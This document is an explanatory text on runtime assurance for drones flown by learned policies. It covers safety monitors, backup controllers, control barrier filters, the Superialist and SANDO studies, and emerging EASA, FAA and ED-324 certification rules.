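A learned policy may still give a dangerous command after proofs, tests and flight records, so engineers can add two programs to guard against one. A *runtime monitor* checks during flight whether the policy may stay in control, and a simpler *backup controller* takes over when the monitor rejects the policy's command. Neither program needs a large neural network, so engineers can verify both with the methods they use for ordinary flight software, even if nobody has verified the policy. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in 2001, and aviation engineers now call it *runtime assurance*. The design also matters for approval because aviation authorities have long experience with conventional software but no settled rules for networks trained by reinforcement learning.

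### When the backup takes over

The monitor does not have to judge whether a command is good. It only has to check that the backup could still keep the drone safe afterwards. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup controller can meet the safety requirement for the rest of the flight. Let $F(x,u)$ be all the states the drone might reach by the next check if it carries out command $u$ in state $x$. The switching rule is

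$$u = \begin{cases} \pi(o) & \text{if every state in } F(x, \pi(o)) \text{ lies in } R \\ b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi(o)$ is the policy's command and $b(x)$ the backup's. A drone that starts in $R$ then stays in $R$ whatever the policy does. Every command the monitor accepts leads to another state in $R$, and every rejection hands the drone to the backup while the backup can still save it.

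The simplest backup brakes to a stop. With speed $v$, a delay $\tau$ before the brakes act, and braking $a$, the drone needs a distance of

$$s = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking of 5 m/s², the drone needs 2 m + 10 m = 12 m to stop. If the sensor's range is 15 m, setting $s$ to 15 m gives a maximum safe speed of about 11.3 m/s. Above that speed, an obstacle could come into range too late for the drone to stop, so the monitor has to limit the speed even when the sensor detects nothing.

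Each row of this table changes one condition in the example.

| Change | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3 m/s |
| The drone must stop 1.5 m short of the obstacle | 10.7 m/s |
| The delay doubles to 0.4 s | 10.4 m/s |
| Braking halves to 2.5 m/s² | 8.2 m/s |
| Fog halves the sensor's range to 7.5 m | 7.7 m/s |

The switching distance must also allow for how far the drone travels between checks. A drone flying at 10 m/s needs 13.5 m to stop 1.5 m short of an obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone covers another metre before the next check, so the backup has to take over at any distance below 14.5 m.

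### Changing a command as little as possible

A full stop is a drastic response to a command that is only slightly too fast. A *control barrier filter* adjusts the command instead. It relies on a barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, and at every step it solves a small optimization problem:

$$\min_u \lVert u - \pi(o) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

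Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number the designer chooses. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the limit but does not let it fall at the limit.

Suppose a drone receives velocity commands and must stay at least 1.5 m from a wall at distance $d$. With $h = d - 1.5$ and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the drone may approach the wall at no more than $d - 1.5$ metres per second. If the policy commands 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter changes nothing at a distance of 6.5 m, where the limit is 5 m/s. At 3.5 m the limit is 2 m/s, so the filter lowers the approach speed to 2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 1 m/s.

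This guarantee assumes that the drone reaches each commanded velocity at once. A drone that follows the limit has to brake at $\alpha v$, which is 2 m/s² at 2 m/s but 10 m/s² at 10 m/s, twice what the drone in the stopping example can manage. Halving $\alpha$ would reduce the braking to what that drone can manage, but it would then have to start slowing 21.5 m from the wall, beyond its sensor's range. Designers of filters for fast drones therefore build the braking distance into $h$.

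Andrew Singletary and colleagues tested a filter on a real racing drone in 2022. It kept the drone inside a virtual boundary at speeds above 100 km/h and ran on a microcontroller weighing 10 grams. A human pilot gave the commands, but the filter could also work with a learned policy because it needs only the command and the drone's state. However, a boundary at known coordinates is easier to avoid than a tree the drone has to detect.

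### Warning signs in the drone's commands

A monitor that calculates stopping distances needs the positions of obstacles. Another kind checks for erratic commands. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) built a monitor of this second kind, called Superialist, in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*. They tested it on PX4-Avoidance, the hand-written planner used in the UAV Testing Competition, not on a learned policy.

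In about 5,000 simulated flights among box-shaped obstacles, the drone often turned back and forth in difficult places while its planner searched for a way through. Superialist therefore reads only the heading commands, 25 values from each five-second window. It passes them to an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learned from 17,191 windows in which the drone stayed well clear of obstacles, so it reconstructs steady flight accurately and erratic flight poorly. Superialist raises an alarm when the average reconstruction error over four windows exceeds a threshold.

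The detection rates come from 731 of the 5,000 flights, which three of the researchers labelled by hand. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a path that looked risky. Superialist detected 84% and 93% of the hesitant flights in the two test sets, but it was worse at predicting danger.

| | More varied obstacle layouts | Layouts from the original Surrealist |
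|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 (52%) | 120 (87%) |
| Safe flights with an alarm | 17 (10%) | 42 (10%) |

On average, the first alarm came 50 seconds before the drone was within 1 m of an obstacle in the first set and 42 seconds before in the second. The drone was still about 3.5 m away when the alarm came, which would give a pilot or a backup controller ample time to act.

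A more sensitive detector would still miss some unsafe flights, because drones don't always hesitate before a failure. In 9 of the 25 unsafe flights and 15 of the 138, the drone flew smoothly into danger. A learned policy would probably also fly smoothly toward a cable its camera had missed, since nothing in its observations would cause it to hesitate.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in service than the table suggests, because unsafe flights would be much rarer. If one flight in 1,000 is unsafe and the rates from the second set apply, 100,000 flights would produce 87 correct alarms and about 10,400 false ones. The real number of false alarms should be lower, since even the safe flights in the study were flown among obstacles chosen to be difficult. Only 39 of the 17,191 training windows exceeded the threshold, all from hesitant flights. An operator would still have to measure the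 rate on its own routes.

### Shared sensors, unsafe stops and frequent takeovers

A backup is meant to make crashes rare by requiring two unlikely failures on the same flight. If a policy gives a dangerous command on one flight in 100, and the monitor and backup fail on one in 100 of those flights, the drone crashes once in 10,000 flights. But the policy and the monitor often use the same sensors, so one fault can affect both. If a sensor fault causes half of the dangerous commands and also prevents the monitor from detecting them, the monitor fails on at least half of the flights where it is needed, and the drone crashes about once in 200 flights.

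Designers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar beside the policy's camera. They can also make the monitor treat every direction without a valid reading as blocked, so that missing data stops the drone. This does not help when a reading is wrong but looks valid, as happened when rain led two Amazon drones to register a landing in mid-air. The backup can brake earlier to allow for errors of limited size, but neither the monitor nor the policy can respond to a cable that no sensor on the aircraft detects.

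Stopping is not always safe. A vehicle or another drone can hit a hovering drone, and a drone whose position estimate is drifting can drift into a wall while trying to hover. The set $R$ should therefore include only states from which the whole backup manoeuvre is safe, through to a landing or a return along the route just flown. This requires a known landing place or a route that has stayed clear.

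The backup needs its own proofs or tests. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry software that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In the falsification competition described earlier, random search found a crash in a simulated F-16 with this kind of system.

A cautious monitor may interrupt so often that the drone cannot do its job. In the simulated tests of a learned barrier function, the additional safeguards intervened in 2 to 13% of steps. Each takeover can also leave the policy in a situation that was rare in training, such as hovering close to a wall. Developers can include the monitor in the training simulator and penalize takeovers, so that the policy learns to stay within the limits. A policy trained this way may come to depend on the monitor, so developers should also test it with the monitor switched off. They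 can also have the backup return control only once there is plenty of room. In the stopping example, the backup could take over at 14.5 m and return control only after the drone had turned towards open space.

Takeovers also provide useful evidence because they are near misses, which accident records leave out. They happen far more often than crashes, so developers need fewer flights to measure a change in their frequency.

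### Planners with built-in guarantees

Developers can also do without a learned policy. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) presents a conventional planner, developed largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that requires every path to be collision-free. The planner builds a map from lidar or depth-camera data, tracks moving obstacles, and computes a new path about 28 to 56 times a second.

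SANDO does not try to predict exactly where a moving obstacle will go. It assumes a maximum speed and reserves all the space the obstacle could reach. The planner divides the path into pieces of equal duration $\Delta t$. For piece $n$, counting from zero, it enlarges the obstacle in every direction by

$$v_{\max}\,(n+1)\,\Delta t + \epsilon + \text{the drone's own half-width}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the obstacle's maximum speed and $\epsilon$ the largest error in its estimated position. If a person can walk at 1.5 m/s and each piece lasts 0.4 s, the first term is 0.6 m for the first piece and 3 m for the fifth. Some earlier planners used the largest value for the whole path, which would block a gap that the drone could safely pass in the first half second.

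SANDO's guarantee covers every moment of the planned path. Many other planners check only separate points in time, and a drone flying at 10 m/s with checks 0.1 s apart travels a metre between them. The guarantee depends on correct limits on the speed and size of obstacles, on position errors, and on how far the drone strays from its path. It doesn't hold if, for example, a cable is missing from the map. It also covers only the current plan. If SANDO finds no new safe path, the drone finishes the old one and then hovers. Kondo and colleagues describe ensuring that a next safe plan exists in moving surroundings as an open problem.

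SANDO succeeded in every simulated flight, both in forests and among moving obstacles. A real drone with all its computing on board made 18 safe flights, 12 of them among moving obstacles. Eighteen flights without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%. The proof also gives engineers a list of assumptions to check, which the flights cannot provide. No comparable list of assumptions exists for a learned policy, but a policy can be more agile or need less computation, and a planner such as SANDO could serve as its backup.

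### European proposals

Khatiri and colleagues note that the European rules for consumer drones mostly cover technical features and where the drones may fly, and do not require the detailed safety assessments of traditional aviation. Proposals on AI made over two years by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) could change this for learned functions.

EASA groups AI systems by how much they involve people. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as assistance to a human, Level 2 as cooperation under human oversight, and Level 3 as operation with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone that navigates a forest on its own with nobody watching would belong to Level 3, but it might count as Level 2 if a pilot could override it at any moment.

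On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposed rules address Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning: *supervised learning*, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and *unsupervised learning*, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning for a later extension, so the proposal does not cover policies trained with PPO or SAC.

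On 3 June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper on AI, which added reinforcement learning and Level 3 to its guidance. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August. A concept paper is not binding, but it indicates what future rules may require. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the new rules list manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among the groups affected.

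EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions, including abnormal and extreme ones. It also wants developers to show that their data represent those conditions and to watch for declining performance in service. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, gives more detail from the earlier concept papers. Developers have to test a network on independent data and state a numerical limit on how much its performance may drop on new inputs. The PAC-Bayes bounds on new obstacle courses are limits of this type. The paper also reports that EASA is exploring formal proofs, runtime monitors and automatically generated tests as acceptable evidence.

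These requirements assume a data set that an inspector can examine. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has a simulator, a reward and a set of training scenarios instead. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the June paper, reports that EASA wants scenarios, like data, to be correct, complete and representative. A developer would then have to justify the obstacle courses and the ranges for domain randomization. There is no agreed way to show that randomly placed pillars represent a forest.

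The same post describes a Level 3 proposal called delegated oversight, in which an independent system replaces the human who would otherwise watch the operation. A runtime monitor could be part of such a system. EASA would also let some systems meet a slightly lower assurance level if they demonstrably make operations safer overall, but never for functions whose failure would be catastrophic.

### The unfinished standard for machine learning

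Authorities usually rely on industry standards for the details. For conventional software, these standards require engineers to trace requirements to code and to run tests until they have exercised all the code. Engineers cannot trace requirements to a network's weights in the same way. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can exercise all of a network's code, so full coverage shows almost nothing about its behaviour.

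Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, formed a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap. Their standard has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first issue of the standard will not cover most drone policies. It is limited to supervised learning and to networks that do not change after training, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It also excludes functions in the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which aviation engineers assign where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second issue. By 30 June 2027, EUROCAE plans to publish a report on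 what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

The evidence for ED-324 consists largely of development records. Engineers document the requirements, the quality of the data, the training and the tests, and show that the network performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in training. A finished drone policy meets one of ED-324's conditions, that the weights no longer change. But nobody labelled its training observations with correct commands, so an inspector has no labels to check.

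Imitation complicates the distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning. The final RAPTOR network learned by copying 1,000 specialist policies, which is supervised learning, but the specialists had learned by reinforcement learning. An inspector could check that the network copies the specialists accurately and still not know whether the specialists' commands were safe.

Imrie and colleagues offer one way to organize the missing evidence. They adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning, using the simulated wheeled vehicle whose test results depended on its starting positions. AMLAS is a method for building structured safety arguments about machine learning, and the ED-324 committee considered the original version, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Davies and Sagoo (2025), in *Towards Verification of Learning-Based UAS Trajectory Generation in Uncertain Environments*, also point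 to the lack of formal verification standards. They propose training drone policies on gradually harder scenarios so that testers can follow how behaviour changes at each step.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the agency wants to use existing safety processes wherever they work, start with functions whose failure would do little harm, and gain early experience with uncrewed, experimental and cargo aircraft. It will consider "learned" systems, which are fixed after training and include most drone policies, before "learning" systems, which continue to change in service.

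In the best-documented project, which is far from a drone policy, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. Although the network was only one part of a larger system, the agency did not lower its requirements.

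The FAA is more interested in the finished network than in how its developers worked, and has criticized ED-324 for emphasizing process. It expects measurements of the network itself, including

- how closely its output matches the expected output,
- how large its errors are likely to be on new inputs, and with what confidence,
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly,
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

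Bound propagation with CROWN could help assess how sensitive a policy is to small input changes. Matching a policy's output to an expected one is harder to define, because several commands may be equally good, such as passing a pillar on the left or on the right. Developers could measure the outcome of the whole flight instead, but they would have to agree with the FAA on the scenarios and their weights. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

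Under the FAA's Part 107, the pilot of a small drone must keep it in view unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which contains rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet FAA-accepted standards and support the declaration with tests, instead of obtaining a full type certificate. The evidence a developer would need for a learned policy depends on the standards that industry bodies write and the FAA accepts.

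### A standard for the monitor

ASTM International's runtime assurance standard, F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to surround a complex function, such as a learned policy, with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers provide conventional evidence for these surrounding parts. The policy can then fly without the evidence its role would otherwise require, because it cannot take the aircraft past the limits the monitor enforces.

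This is the easiest route for a learned policy, since it does not depend on how the policy learned. It suits hazards that a simple program can recognize, such as leaving a permitted area, flying too low or exceeding a speed limit. Avoiding a branch is much harder to monitor, because if only a neural network can detect the branch, the monitor needs one too, and the developers must again verify a learned function. Under the standard, developers are also responsible for showing that the limits are right and that the backup works in every state where it might take over.

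### Approval by flight hours

In 2022 the FAA also granted a type certificate to Matternet's M2, a delivery quadrotor, largely on the basis of its flight record. Under the agency's "durability and reliability" criteria, a manufacturer must fly a set number of hours without a failure that leads to loss of control, a departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery zones. The mix of routes and flight profiles must represent the intended operation. The criteria also require the manufacturer to test the software, control changes to it and have a system for reporting problems.

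The bound of about $3/n$ for flights without a failure works for hours too, if the failure rate stays constant. After $T$ hours without a failure, the rate is at most

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T} \text{ per hour}$$

at 95% confidence. Showing that a drone fails less than once in 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours, which ten drones could fly in 38 days at eight hours a day. For airliners, the usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flight alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, which is why regulators of large aircraft depend on design evidence.

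Flight hours suit learned policies in one respect, because they are evidence about the whole aircraft and do not require anyone to explain the network. A flight in which the backup successfully takes over also counts in the manufacturer's favour, provided the drone lands where it should. But hours flown in calm weather are weak evidence of how the drone will handle gusts.

Retraining is harder to deal with, because hours flown with the old policy may not apply to the new one. If the monitor and backup stay the same, their record remains relevant, but the new policy may put the drone in states the backup has never had to recover from.
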